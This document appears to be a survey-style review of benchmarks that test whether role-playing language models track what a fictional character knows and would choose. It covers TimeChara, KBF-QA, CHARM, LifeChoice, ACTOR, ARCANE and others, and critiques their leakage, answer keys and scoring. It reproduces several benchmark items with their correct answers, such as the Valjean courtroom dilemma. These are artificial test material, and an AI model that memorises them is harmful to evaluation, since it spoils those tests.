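| Past-only | 65.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| All items | 64.5 | 69.5 | 87.5 |
| Personality (1–7) | 6.26 | 6.28 | 6.05 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time about events that the character attended, so ignorance of the books can't explain its 46% on future events. The model may be going along with whatever the interviewer takes for granted. Future questions and false-premise questions both assert that an event has happened. GPT-4 Turbo, which did about as well as GPT-4o overall, got 74% on true past-only questions and only 44% on those with a false premise.

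A habit of accepting the question's premise can't be the whole explanation, though. Ahn and colleagues took 15 questions about the end of the last *Harry Potter* book and put them to Harry or Hermione at the start of each of the seven school years. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes when the events were at least four years away, and got 93% right when they were one to three years away. When the events fell in the same school year, it got 47%. A model that accepted every premise would have failed at all distances. Fifteen questions are not many, but the pattern makes sense, because it is easier to see that an eleven-year-old has no wife than to put two events of the same year in order.

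The personality scores hardly reflect these errors. Even when more than a third of the replies were wrong about what the character knew, the average score was 6.26 out of 7. A first-year Harry who describes the flight with great loyalty to Ron sounds just like Harry, and the personality judge isn't asked to consider when in the story he is speaking. A character's values may also change over a story, a subtler problem that TimeChara doesn't cover.

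### Checking the date before answering

The last column of the table comes from a procedure that Ahn and colleagues call Narrative-Experts. The same model that plays the character does two separate jobs before it replies in character. It first works out which book and chapter the question refers to, and a program compares that with the character's position in the story. If the event lies in the future, the prompt gets a note that says so and tells the model not to answer. If the event is in the past, the model lists who was in the scene, and gets a different note if the character was absent.

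In the version with retrieval, the model also gets up to six relevant passages from the books. The steps that check time and presence can use all of them, but the final reply can use only passages from before the character's moment. When GPT-4 Turbo got the relevant passages with no cutoff and no checks, its past-only score rose from 59% to 72% because it knew more of the story. Its score on future questions fell from 46.5% to 33.5% because the passages also gave it more to reveal.

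Together, the checks and retrieval raised GPT-4o's overall score from 64.5% to 87.5%, but the procedure is tailored to the benchmark. The time check identifies future items and the presence check identifies past-absence items, which are two of the benchmark's own categories. The procedure also works only if the model can identify where the scene falls in the story, which should be much easier for *Harry Potter* than for an obscure book. GPT-4o's score on events that the character attended fell from 90% to 86%, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to occasional mistakes in the checks.

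GPT-3.5's results show that a correct note about timing may not be enough to produce a correct answer. With retrieval, the model's time check recognised 89.5% of the future events, but its in-character answers handled only 46% of the future questions correctly. In most of the failures, the model discussed an event that its check had already identified as being in the future.

GPT-4o's personality score fell slightly as it got better at tracking what the character knows. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the judge gives higher scores to replies that disclose a lot, since a character who says "I don't know what you mean" has little chance to show personality. If so, training a model to score well with such a judge would reward it for revealing later parts of the story.

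### A memory for each character

In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the problem by giving each character a separate memory. Their system, ReverieMem, has three layers. One holds first-person summaries of the scenes where the character was present. Another holds individual facts from the book, each labeled with the characters who can know it. The third holds samples of how the character speaks and behaves in different moods.

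A character can learn a fact by taking part in an event or by observing it. Some facts are available to everyone in an organisation. In *Around the World in Eighty Days*, for instance, members of the Reform Club can see Phileas Fogg's photograph on display there. Others are common knowledge, such as the long summer evenings in *Tom Sawyer*. To answer a question, the system recalls relevant scenes, searches only the facts that this character may know, and repeats the search until it has enough information or reaches a limit. If it doesn't find enough, the character is supposed to admit not knowing the answer.

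The researchers test this with KBF-QA, a set of 4,386 questions on eight books, including *Dracula*, *Treasure Island* and a Chinese translation of *Solaris*. Every question has four possible answers and a fifth option, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge." The character can know the answer to 2,442 of the questions, and for the other 1,944 the right choice is to refuse.

Both sorts of question appear in the examples for Dr. Seward, who runs the asylum in *Dracula*. One is where his patient went after slipping away one night. The correct answer is a deserted house, because Seward found him there. Another is whom his dear friend imitated in private before her illness got worse. The friend is Lucy, who had decided to keep a diary as Mina does, and "Mina Harker" is one of the options. But Lucy wrote this in her own diary, and nothing shows that Seward has read it by that point, so he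 should refuse to answer. The date matters because the characters later pool their journals.

A system could do well on one half of the test by always answering, or on the other by always refusing. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues combine the two accuracies in a weighted harmonic mean. If there are *m* recall questions with accuracy *r* and *n* refusal questions with accuracy *s*, then

score = (*m* + *n*) / (*m*/*r* + *n*/*s*)

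which is low whenever either accuracy is low. Simple retrieval, for example, gets 63.8% on recall and 10.0% on refusal. Ordinary accuracy would be about 40%, but the combined score is 18.9%. The main results, all obtained with GPT-5 mini as the underlying model, were:

| System | Recall (%) | Refusal (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Simple retrieval from the book | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
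| BookWorld, an earlier system for characters from novels | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without limits on who knows what | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem with random labels | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

ReverieMem beats the best rival by 34.6 points, but it has an advantage because the same labels of who can know what guide its search and determine whether refusal is the correct answer. If Lucy's diary is labelled as something Seward can't know about, ReverieMem never retrieves the fact, and refusal is scored as correct. A mistaken label could therefore raise its score. Tang and colleagues checked the labels against the books and discarded doubtful items, but independent readers haven't yet repeated the work. A fairer comparison would use an answer key written by people who had no part in building the memory, or give the rival systems the same labels.

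The last two rows are better evidence, because the facts stay the same and only the labels change. They show that accurate labels help with both refusal and recall. But even with the right labels, ReverieMem wrongly answers almost a fifth of the questions it should refuse and misses almost a third of those it should answer.

The 36.4% recall score for a profile alone is surprisingly low compared with the near-perfect scores on *Wings of Fire*. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the questions often refer to minor events indirectly. Some of the errors may also be unnecessary refusals, which Tang and colleagues don't count separately. So a low score on questions put to a character doesn't measure only what the model remembers about the book.

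### Knowing the limit and crossing it anyway

When a model reveals something its character shouldn't know, it may have misjudged what the character knows, or it may have judged correctly and answered anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these errors by testing the model in two separate runs. In one, the model plays the character and says whether the character has heard of a modern concept, or of a person or character from outside the character's world. In the other, it gets a factual multiple-choice question about the same thing, with an option to decline. The test uses 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions.

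The models usually denied knowledge correctly but often answered factual questions they should have declined. GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowledge 86.9% of the time but declined to answer only 45.2% of the factual questions. The corresponding figures were 94.0% and 64.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 91.3% and 18.9% for the older GPT-4o.

A test of this kind works only if the model knows the fact it is supposed to withhold. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, a 2026 paper on predicting real events, makes the general point that a model can respect a cutoff without effort if it never learned what happened later. To check this, Han and colleagues asked the model a related question while it played the outside figure, who would know the answer. GPT-5.5 passed this check in 98.3% of the cases where it had denied knowledge and then picked the true answer, so lucky guesses can't account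 for many of its failures.

They also found regional differences. Models crossed a limit they had recognised in 50.2% of cases for characters from English-speaking countries and 58.5% for Spanish characters, compared with 38.9% for Korean and 39.7% for Indonesian characters. Han and colleagues suggest that knowledge about well-documented characters is harder to suppress. That is possible, but there are only eight characters per region, and the fact a model has to suppress is about the outside figure or concept rather than the character.

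The multiple-choice format may make the failure look worse than it would be in conversation. A list of four answers looks like an exam, so the model may answer as if it were taking a test instead of playing the character. In TimeChara's free-text interviews, GPT-4 Turbo had no trouble with events many years in the character's future.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses free-text replies and puts the secret in the prompt, so the results don't depend on the model's memory of a book. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model can read the sentence that the character can't understand. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang counts how often replies mention the hidden fact from their own scene and subtracts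 how often they mention the twin's, to correct for lucky guesses.

Eleven smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, used speech that the character couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech that the character couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above. When asked out of character, most of them could correctly say what the character had perceived. The leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within 1 point of the guessing rate and Claude Opus 5.5 within 5.4, and all four still passed on what the character was allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in one condition, but only 3 when set to reason more before replying.

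This is much better than GPT-4o's behaviour in 2024, though the tasks differ too much to compare the numbers directly. The result also depends somewhat on the prompt. When Zhang changed the instructions, character description, scene layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point. For one open model, Gemma-4-31B, changing the layout alone raised the figure from 0 to 62. A benchmark that uses a single prompt could therefore show almost perfect discretion or hardly any in the same model, depending on the prompt.

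The most reliable remedy in the experiments was to show the model only what the character could perceive. This is easy in a game, which already records who hears what. It is much harder with a published novel, because removing the later chapters from the prompt doesn't remove them from the model's training. *OracleProto* (2026), a paper on forecasting, cites research in which giving models a past date, or telling them to ignore known outcomes, did not reliably limit them to what they would have known at the time.

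## Can a character's choice in the book serve as the right answer?

Researchers have turned the choices that characters make in novels into dilemma questions. They stop the story just before a character makes a decision, give the model some account of the story so far, and ask what the character does next. The right answer is the canonical decision, the choice that the character makes in the source. The novel's author therefore decided the correct answer, whereas nobody outside the project knows who decided the correct answers to the dilemmas in *Beyond One World*.

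Leakage is a risk because the novel may have been in the model's training data. The author's choice also may not be the only one that would have fitted the character.

### Jean Valjean in the courtroom

The best-known test of this kind is LifeChoice, which covers 1,462 decisions in 388 novels. Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Character is Destiny* (2024). They used SuperSummary, a study-guide website where literary experts describe the main characters, summarise each chapter and analyse the book. GPT-4 read each novel's guide and picked out an important decision for each main character, the motive behind it, and the relevant chapters. It then located the point where the text should stop, and wrote a scenario, a question and four options. One option is the canonical decision, and the other three are supposed to be plausible for an arbitrary person, so that common sense alone isn't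 enough to identify the answer.

Ten students then marked each item out of 8 for its fit with the character and the plot, the plausibility of the wrong options, and its match with the motive. Xu and colleagues kept the items that averaged more than 6. Their example comes from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*:

- **Scenario:** A court is about to convict an innocent man because he looks like Jean Valjean. The man will go to the gallows unless Valjean comes forward. Valjean has become a respected mayor under a new identity and has adopted a girl, Cosette.
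- **Question:** What will Valjean do?
- **Options:** (A) Keep silent and let the man take the punishment. (B) Persuade the man to run away. (C) Tell the court the truth and sacrifice himself. (D) Look for a legal loophole that could save them both.
- **Correct answer:** C.
- **Motive:** Valjean values honesty and justice, so he turns himself in to save the man.

The scenario gets the novel's plot wrong. In the novel, Valjean takes in Cosette only after the trial, and the man in the dock faces hard labour for life, not the gallows. Because of these errors, the Valjean in the item must either confess and abandon a child who already lives with him, or stay silent and let a man die. The answer key uses the choice Valjean made in a slightly different situation. The students who checked the items worked from study guides, not the novels, so they could easily have missed such errors.

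Option C is also what a generic hero would do, a weakness that the item shares with many of the superhero dilemmas.

Most of the novels were too long for the models of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 a description of the character, some passages retrieved from the earlier text, or both. Their own method, CharMap, first asks the model which parts of the description bear on the decision, then uses those parts to search for passages. GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, was:

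| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy | With the motive added |
|---|---|---|
| Passages found by keyword | 26.08 | 75.88 |
| Passages found by meaning | 35.66 | 78.24 |
| Expert description | 55.17 | 90.23 |
| Expert description and passages | 62.92 | 95.46 |
| Expert description and CharMap passages | 67.95 | 96.87 |

The passages found by keyword did hardly better than guessing. After correction for chance, 62.92% becomes 0.51 and 67.95% becomes 0.57.

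The expert descriptions helped most, but the experts wrote them after reading the whole book, so they could reveal the character's choice. GPT-4 was supposed to cut everything from the decision onwards, which is hard to do with a character sketch that doesn't follow the order of events. One sample description, of a lawyer in David Baldacci's *A Calamity of Souls*, mentions that he sets aside his fear and defends a man accused of murder, which would give away the answer if GPT-4 failed to cut it.

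Valjean's motive includes the fact that he turns himself in, which is the answer. A score of 95% on such items mostly measures reading comprehension, so the high scores in the last column are weaker evidence that the motives are sound than Xu and colleagues take them to be.

For a human comparison, three students answered questions about six novels they had never heard of. When they read the full text up to each character's decision, they got 92.01% right. Each novel had three to five questions, one per character, for a total of 18 to 30. With 25 questions, a score of 92% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

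The students did much worse when they had only the short profiles that GPT-4 used. They got 66.82% with the ordinary profile and 74.78% with CharMap's, compared with 63.05% and 68.10% for GPT-4. So most of the gap between GPT-4 and the human score arises because the humans had read the book and GPT-4 had only a summary. But giving models the whole text didn't close the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.83% with the full text and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 61.14%, both slightly less than with CharMap. The full text evidently contains what a person needs to predict the decision, but the models of 2024 couldn't use it well.

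### Reasoning or remembering?

To limit leakage, Xu and colleagues left out very popular books and replaced the names of characters and places with placeholders. To check whether GPT-4 did better on famous novels, they sampled books in groups of thirty by number of reviews on Douban, a Chinese review site, and added thirty novels published too late for GPT-4 to have read. Accuracy was markedly higher on books with more than 5,000 reviews. On books with fewer, it was about the same as on the new novels, so they made 5,000 reviews the upper limit for the dataset.

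The new novels make this a good check because they show how well the model does when it can't rely on memory. The limit on reviews is cruder, since an English novel can be widely read and discussed in English and still have few reviews on a Chinese site. *Les Misérables* is well known, so either the filter failed to exclude it or Xu and colleagues chose it only as an illustration.

Another experiment tested 40 characters, giving GPT-4 only the first fifth of the story before the decision, then two fifths, and so on. With the shortest extracts, accuracy was close to chance for most characters, and it rose as the model received more of the story. A model reciting remembered answers should have done well from the start, so this is some evidence against memorization. The low early scores also suggest that the wrong options were plausible, since sensible guesses about people in general barely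 improved on chance.

All this concerns one model from 2023, and a later model may know many more of the books. The published version of the work, *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), enlarged the dataset to 2,512 decisions from 470 books.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the smaller dataset as one of ten tests in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, scored 87%. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 67% before further training, about the same as GPT-4 with CharMap. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the small model's score to 69%. Sun and colleagues also tried training it with written criticism. A judge model commented on each answer, the small model answered again with access to the comments, and the training used both attempts. The model trained this way scored 80%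 without receiving any comments during the test.

These figures come from 100 sampled decisions, so the margin of error on GPT-5.4's 87% is about seven percentage points either way. Sun and colleagues report 1,024 training examples for each test and a pool of 600 LifeChoice test items. That makes 1,624, more than the 1,462 decisions they report for the dataset, so either some training examples were repeated or some decisions were used for both training and testing.

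Sun and colleagues also use different prompts from the earlier ones. They give the model a biography of the character that averages about 26,000 characters of text, or 6,500 tokens, and covers the character's development in the novel. They don't say where the biography stops or mention replacing names, and their printed example leaves the names in.

That example concerns Amelia Choquet, a police cadet in Louise Penny's *A Great Reckoning*. A professor offers to secure her place at the academy in exchange for sex, and threatens to expel her when she refuses. The options are to accept, to reject him and defy the threat, to report him, or to transfer elsewhere. The correct answer is to reject him. But the scenario already includes her refusal, so a model can rule out accepting without the biography or the novel. A reader could also reasonably expect her to both reject him and report him.

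How much could memory contribute to a score of 87%? Suppose a model remembers the canonical decision for a share *m* of the items and gets a share *r* of the others right by reasoning. Then

accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*

A model that reasons no better than GPT-4 did with CharMap has an *r* of 0.68, and it would reach 87% by remembering 60% of the decisions. A model that remembers none of them would need an *r* of 0.87. The second model would be far better at understanding characters, but both would get the same score. Distinguishing them would require testing on novels published after the model's training ended, as Xu and colleagues did in 2024, and Sun and colleagues report no such comparison. So GPT-5.4 may well be better than GPT-4 at predicting characters' decisions, but we don't know by how much.

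### Predicting the next action

Important decisions are rare, so a test can use many more scenes if it also includes ordinary actions. Peng and Shang (2025), in *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing*, did this with the Fandom Benchmark, which has 83 characters and 5,141 scenes from six works, among them *A Game of Thrones*, *Fullmetal Alchemist* and *Avatar: The Last Airbender*. The material comes from Fandom, a site that hosts fan-written encyclopedias. A language model picked out sentences in the plot summaries that describe a character doing something concrete. Each of these sentences becomes a reference answer, and the text before it becomes the scene. The model under test gets the scene, a profile without spoilers, and a question that keeps the reply on the subject.

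Peng and Shang score the free-text replies by entailment, giving 100 points if the reference answer implies the predicted action, 50 if the two are neutral to each other, and 0 if they conflict. A vague reply that doesn't conflict with the reference answer can therefore get 50, so a score in the fifties is weak evidence that the model matched the character's choice.

The leading models of 2025 scored high even without a profile. In *Codified Finite-State Machines for Role-Playing*, Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 on the benchmark, and it scored 80.39 for the main characters with no profile. A written profile raised this to 81.10. Their best method, a program that tracks the character's current state, such as whether Daenerys is recruiting or conquering, reached 82.65.

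A profile may add little because many scenes leave only one obvious thing to do. In one item from *Haruhi Suzumiya*, a friend phones the schoolboy Kyon in a panic and asks him to meet her. The question is what Kyon does next. He meets her, as nearly anybody would. The rest of the reference answer is about what his friends then tell him, which has nothing to do with his character. This explanation is more likely than the alternative, that GPT-4.1 already knows these famous characters. If that were the reason, it should have had more trouble with minor characters, but without a profile it scored at least as high on them as on the main ones in all five works that have both.

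### Rules from earlier scenes

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees*, made the benchmark more fine-grained by splitting the plot summaries into sequences of single actions. They paired every action by a main character with a scene made up of the ten actions before it, which gave 20,778 pairs for 45 characters in eight works. For each character, they used the first half of the story for learning and the second half for testing.

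What they learned was a set of rules of the form "if the scene is like this, the character tends to do that". A made-up rule for Haruhi, a domineering schoolgirl who runs a club, might be "if someone objects to her plan, she presses on with it". The procedure has four steps:

1. A program groups scenes and actions that resemble each other.
2. GPT-4.1 looks at each group and proposes rules that might explain it.
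3. A smaller model checks each rule against the character's actions in the first half of the story, and counts how many support it and how many contradict it.
4. The program keeps a rule that does well, discards one that does badly, and tries to refine one in between by adding further conditions.

Refinement makes the rules branch into what Peng and colleagues call a codified decision tree. A rule's accuracy is *e* / (*e* + *c*), where *e* is the number of actions that support it and *c* is the number that contradict it. Neutral actions don't count. A rule with 30 supporting actions, 5 contradicting ones and 65 neutral ones therefore has an accuracy of 30/35, or 0.86, although it predicts only 30 of the 100 actions.

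When the model meets a new scene, it answers the tree's questions about it and receives only the rules that apply. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got these average scores:

| Help given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.57 |
| Fine-tuning on the earlier scenes | 45.68 |
| Examples of similar earlier scenes | 56.01 |
| Profile summarised by a model | 56.91 |
| Profile written by fans | 58.33 |
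| Fans' profile turned into rules | 59.30 |
| Decision tree | 60.82 |
| Decision tree with a smaller checking model | 61.01 |

The trees beat the fans' profiles by about two and a half points. The gain was modest but consistent across the eight works, even though the fans could draw on everything they knew about the characters and the trees used only the first half of the story. Fine-tuning did worse than no help. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model repeated actions from the first half instead of learning how the character behaves.

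The trees helped much more with conversation. On dialogue from the music franchise *BanG Dream!*, the average score rose from 65.50 without them to 77.71 with them. Perhaps the way people talk is more regular than the way they act when the plot changes direction.

Splitting the story in half keeps the test scenes out of the rules, but the model may still have read those scenes in training. In *BOOKMARKS*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding stories that came out after GPT-5.1 was trained. They also scored more strictly, using a judge model that compares the predicted action with the one in the story on emotion, intent, reasoning, stance and content, and gives a yes or no for each.

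GPT-5.1 matched 32% to 45% of these points, depending on the work, without any memory of the earlier story, and 36% to 49% with a system that searches the earlier story for relevant information. On *Magical Girl Witch Trials*, a mystery game from July 2025 whose characters were new to the model, it matched 38% without the search system and 44% with it. On *Haruhi Suzumiya*, which is two decades old and well known, the figures were 32% and 36%. The stories differ in difficulty, which limits the comparison, but these results give no sign that fame helps much. A model may have learned a famous story's plot without learning each small action in it. That would make fine-grained prediction more resistant to leakage than questions about a novel's major decisions, which plot summaries mention.

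### Wrong options that are out of character

*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine a large number of scenes with the simple scoring of multiple choice. It uses language models to extract characters' speech and other behaviour from 143 literary works, leaving out routine actions that reveal nothing about the character. It calls a behaviour "key" if the character had reasonable alternatives and the choice made a lasting change or affected what could happen later. Valjean's confession would qualify, and so could a decision not to answer a letter. A separate step checks each candidate against the later plot and keeps the label only if there is evidence of a lasting effect.

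The benchmark has 17,560 questions with four options, and 8,221 of them concern key behaviours. The model being tested receives a profile of the character at that point in the story, earlier behaviour and the current scene, with all names and titles removed. One option is what the character does in the book. A language model wrote the other three to be plausible in the situation but inconsistent with this character, and matched them to the real behaviour in length and form so that a longer or more detailed option wouldn't stand out. These requirements are stricter than LifeChoice's, where a wrong option only has to be something a person might do.

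Gao and colleagues also trained three models to prefer the real behaviour to one of the invented ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best of these and of five of the others, which were untrained or trained differently. "New works" are 28 books that the training didn't include.

| Model | All items | New works | Key behaviours | Other behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER-8B, trained for role-play | 57.41 | 58.46 | 60.56 | 54.63 |
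| HER-32B, trained for role-play | 65.65 | 66.93 | 67.24 | 64.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.15 | 70.59 | 69.97 | 68.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.96 | 76.79 | 76.85 | 77.05 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.30 | 78.96 | 79.14 | 77.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on *ACTOR* | 86.00 | 85.68 | 86.40 | 85.65 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that existing models struggle with the task. This seems too harsh, since they tested no leading commercial model and a fairly small open one still scored 78%. More surprisingly, key behaviours were about as easy to predict as the others, though a turning point should be harder to predict than a passing remark. This may mean that the difficulty comes mostly from how the options are written.

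One printed example, recognisably from Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, illustrates this worry. A young law student, heir to a baronet, meets the baronet's eldest daughter in London. The options are that he behaves agreeably, regards her with open disdain, defers slavishly to her father, or presses her hand "with ardent presumption". The first is correct, but the other three are all extreme, so a test-taker could pick it without reading about the character.

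The profile gives no temperament, values or goals for him, because the story has only just introduced him. The only earlier behaviour in the prompt is his reception of the baronet's overtures without warmth, which fits disdain better than charm. In the novel he does despise the family, but hides it on this occasion. Open disdain would have been bad manners, but it is hard to see how it would have been out of character.

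This matters for the 86% too. The same process wrote the wrong options for training and testing, so the trained model may have learned partly to recognise invented behaviour. Its gain on new works doesn't rule this out, because the same process wrote the wrong options there. Gao and colleagues don't report the simple check of showing a model the four options without any information about the character or the scene. Removing the profile or the recent behaviour did lower accuracy in all the trained models, so they use this information to some extent. In free conversation, a judge gave the trained 14B model a higher overall mark than the untrained one, but a lower mark for fidelity to the character (38.50, compared with 42.95).

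Removing names only partly hides which book a question comes from. When Gao and colleagues put the names and titles back, every model improved, and the trained models gained between half a point and two points. But a plot can identify a book without them. Another example has a formerly cold man who used to hate Christmas and a clerk who arrives eighteen and a half minutes late, and few readers would need the name Scrooge to recognize the story.

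### Would another choice have been out of character?

Xu and colleagues justify using novels by arguing that good authors plan important choices to fit the characters who make them. Their human result supports this. Students who had never heard of a novel could usually tell what a character would do, so the earlier chapters must have largely determined the choice.

Readers also predict a character's choices from their knowledge of how stories work. When a detective is offered a bribe in chapter three, we expect a refusal partly because of who the detective is and partly because accepting would end the story too early. Batman refuses to kill the Joker on principle, but his refusal also lets the publisher keep using the Joker in new stories. A correct prediction may therefore reflect an understanding of what the author needs more than of how the character thinks.

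Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two influences by having GPT-4 sort the decisions into two groups. Character-driven decisions arise from things like personality, values or relationships. In plot-driven decisions, the character mainly reacts to outside events such as a pursuit or a betrayal. With CharMap, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70% of the decisions that came from personality and 66% of those that came from values, but only 55% of those about puzzles and secrets and 52% of those about exploration. With each kind of motive weighted equally, the averages are about 63% for character-driven decisions and 58% for plot-driven ones.

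The kind of information that helped also differed between types of decision. For decisions that came from personality, a description alone gave 62% and retrieved passages alone 36%. For decisions about intrigue and betrayal, the passages did slightly better, at 54% against 49%. We should expect this if personality decisions depend on what someone is like and intrigue decisions depend on what has just happened. The division is rough, because a betrayal can reveal a lot about the character who commits it, and because a model assigned the labels. Still, a benchmark meant to measure fidelity to character should report the two groups separately. Xu and colleagues concede that an author's plotting can produce "illogical choices", and a model that fails to predict one of those hasn't necessarily misunderstood the character.

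Even when a choice expresses a character, other choices may have expressed him as well. On the night before the trial, Hugo's Valjean resolves to confess, then resolves to keep silent, and sets out for the court still undecided. He is tempted to keep silent because he has spent years hiding and has done a lot of good under his false name. If he had stayed at home, he would have been a different man in the later chapters, but still a believable one. Yet the answer key marks silence as simply wrong.

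A novel shows each decision only once, so we can't learn from it how likely the alternatives were. If characters, as written up to that point, would make the canonical choice eight times out of ten on average, even a reader who understood them perfectly would score about 80%, and any higher score would come from luck, memory or a feeling for plots. Sun and colleagues praise the question about Amelia Choquet by calling all four of its options "psychologically plausible", but that is also a reason to doubt that three of them deserve no credit.

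Some researchers allow for this by letting the model make several predictions and counting the best. With three attempts instead of one, GPT-5.1's score on *Magical Girl Witch Trials* rose from 44% to 52%. This method penalizes a model less when its first prediction is a reasonable alternative, but it also rewards guessing widely. It would be better to ask several people who have read up to the same page how well each option fits the character, and give credit accordingly. That would cost more, and the answer key would still depend on interpretation, but disagreements between readers would be visible.

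Repeated behaviour is stronger evidence of character than a single decision. If a rule that fits the first half of a story also predicts actions in the second, as the decision trees did to a modest extent, it probably captures something lasting about the character. But the decisions readers remember best are often ones that break a habit. In the Scrooge item, the book has Scrooge raise the salary of his clerk, who has arrived late. The untrained Qwen 2.5 7B instead had him punish the clerk and refuse to help the clerk's family, as he would have done for most of his life.

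## How can a test ask about situations the story never shows?

A model can know that Scrooge raises his clerk's salary because it has read *A Christmas Carol*. But a test can also ask what Scrooge would do if a poor boy returned his lost purse and asked for a reward. Dickens never wrote that scene, so the model has to work out an answer from what Scrooge is like. It should reach different answers for the miser of the first chapter and the reformed man of the last.

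An invented situation prevents direct recall, but a model can still borrow from a similar scene. On Christmas morning, Scrooge promises a boy half a crown if he fetches the turkey quickly, which is a strong hint about the purse. The test therefore prevents more recall when the situation is less like anything in the book.

Neither the model nor the tester can look up the answer to a question about a situation the story never shows. In LifeChoice, by contrast, Xu and colleagues ask for decisions that the novel records. Without such a record, the tester has to argue for an answer from some account of the character, so a flawed account can produce a wrong answer.

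### Arguing from a character's values

The account can be as simple as a ranked list of the character's values. RVBench, a 2025 benchmark that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, uses such lists for 25 characters. It first has the model answer the Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire in character. In this psychological test, respondents read descriptions of various people and rate how much each person resembles them. The answers give a score for each value, such as security or achievement, to compare with the character's own scores.

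RVBench then puts the character in dilemmas and checks whether the choices fit the order of the character's values. If a character puts loyalty above ambition, for example, a model that has him betray a friend for a promotion is playing him wrongly. Of the models tested, GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came closest to the characters' values. The survey gives no scores but reports that the models' values were still less consistent, stable and flexible than the characters'.

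According to *RoleCDE* (2026), a later benchmark of dilemmas, RVBench measures preferences or consistency and misses how a role's values guide decisions when they conflict. That criticism seems a little harsh, since a dilemma does set values against each other, but a ranking of values often can't settle a dilemma. Suppose a character gives honesty a weight of 3 and loyalty a weight of 2, and chooses the option with the higher score, calculated as weight times stakes. He can tell a small lie to keep a friend out of prison. If the stakes are 1 for honesty and 5 for loyalty, telling the truth scores 3 × 1 = 3 and lying scores 2 × 5 = 10, so he lies even though he ranks honesty higher. The ranking predicts his choice only when the stakes on both sides are similar, and someone has to judge whether they are.

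A single ranking also can't be right for Scrooge both before and after the ghosts visit him.

### One question, several right answers

*ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives its answers from an account of how each character changes. The benchmark covers 87 characters from 19 works, most of them novels from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It describes each character through several arcs, 570 in all. Each arc follows the character along one psychological dimension and is divided into phases, which are stretches of the story where the character's position on that dimension is fairly stable.

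One of Harry Potter's arcs runs from "punitive justice" in Book 1 to "empathic forgiveness" in Book 5. The question for this arc is how Harry responds when a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks for his help. The right answer is that he refuses in the early phase, hesitates in the middle phase, and agrees in the late phase. A model that plays Harry the same way in every phase must get at least some of these wrong. TimeChara also places characters at particular moments, but it tests only what they know.

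The example doesn't quite fit Book 1, where Harry is eleven and can hardly have been bullied ten years earlier. The novels do contain a similar situation early in Book 7, when Harry shakes hands with his cousin Dudley, who bullied him throughout their childhood. But a model that relied on the handshake would have the eleven-year-old Harry help the bully too, which is wrong according to the answer key.

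Language models build the arcs in three steps:

1. A model goes through the work chapter by chapter in two separate passes. In one it notes events that affect the character psychologically, and in the other it describes the character's feelings, beliefs, aims and relationships. From each set of notes it proposes three to five dimensions of inner change for a character who changes a lot, and further dimensions for relationships that develop. It divides each into phases, with chapter numbers and key moments.
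2. A model compares the two sets of proposals and merges those that match. It then decides which of the others to keep, flag as doubtful or discard.
3. Three model "critics" assess each arc from a structural, a psychological and a historical point of view, and have to cite published scholarship in support. For the twelve works that Song and colleagues use for training, two votes out of three are enough. For the five works in the main test, human readers decide.

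A model then writes the questions. It looks for a decision that the character would make one way in some phases and the other way in others. Then it invents a scene that calls for this decision and could happen in any phase, and it writes a reference answer for each phase. Each answer consists of an action, a thought and sometimes a line of speech, and it may use only what the character knows by that chapter.

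One question places Anna Karenina at a harvest supper in a farming village, where two households are quarrelling over a strip of meadow. The man whose favour matters most to her is waiting to see whether she will speak. In her first phase, she steps between the benches and proposes that they share the meadow until the elders can measure it. In her second phase, she lowers her eyes and suggests a mild compromise, careful not to look at the man for long. She acts as peacemaker both times, so the two answers differ mostly in how she looks at him and what she is thinking.

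The 4,854 questions are of three kinds, according to their distance from the source:

- **Scenes from the book.** The model bases the scene on an actual passage. The passage supplies the right answer for the phase in which it occurs, but the model has to invent the answers for the other phases.
- **New scenes in the same world.** Harry is still at Hogwarts, for example, in a situation that Rowling never wrote.
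- **Scenes outside that world.** The character keeps the same name and personality but lives in another period, such as a pre-industrial village or the near future, with nothing from the original setting.

### What the arc adds

The model under test replies in its own words and gives its reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as the LLM judge, then scores the reply from 1 to 100 on four measures:

- **Action.** Does the character use the same strategy as in the reference answer, such as confronting or avoiding someone, with the same emotional tone and towards the same person?
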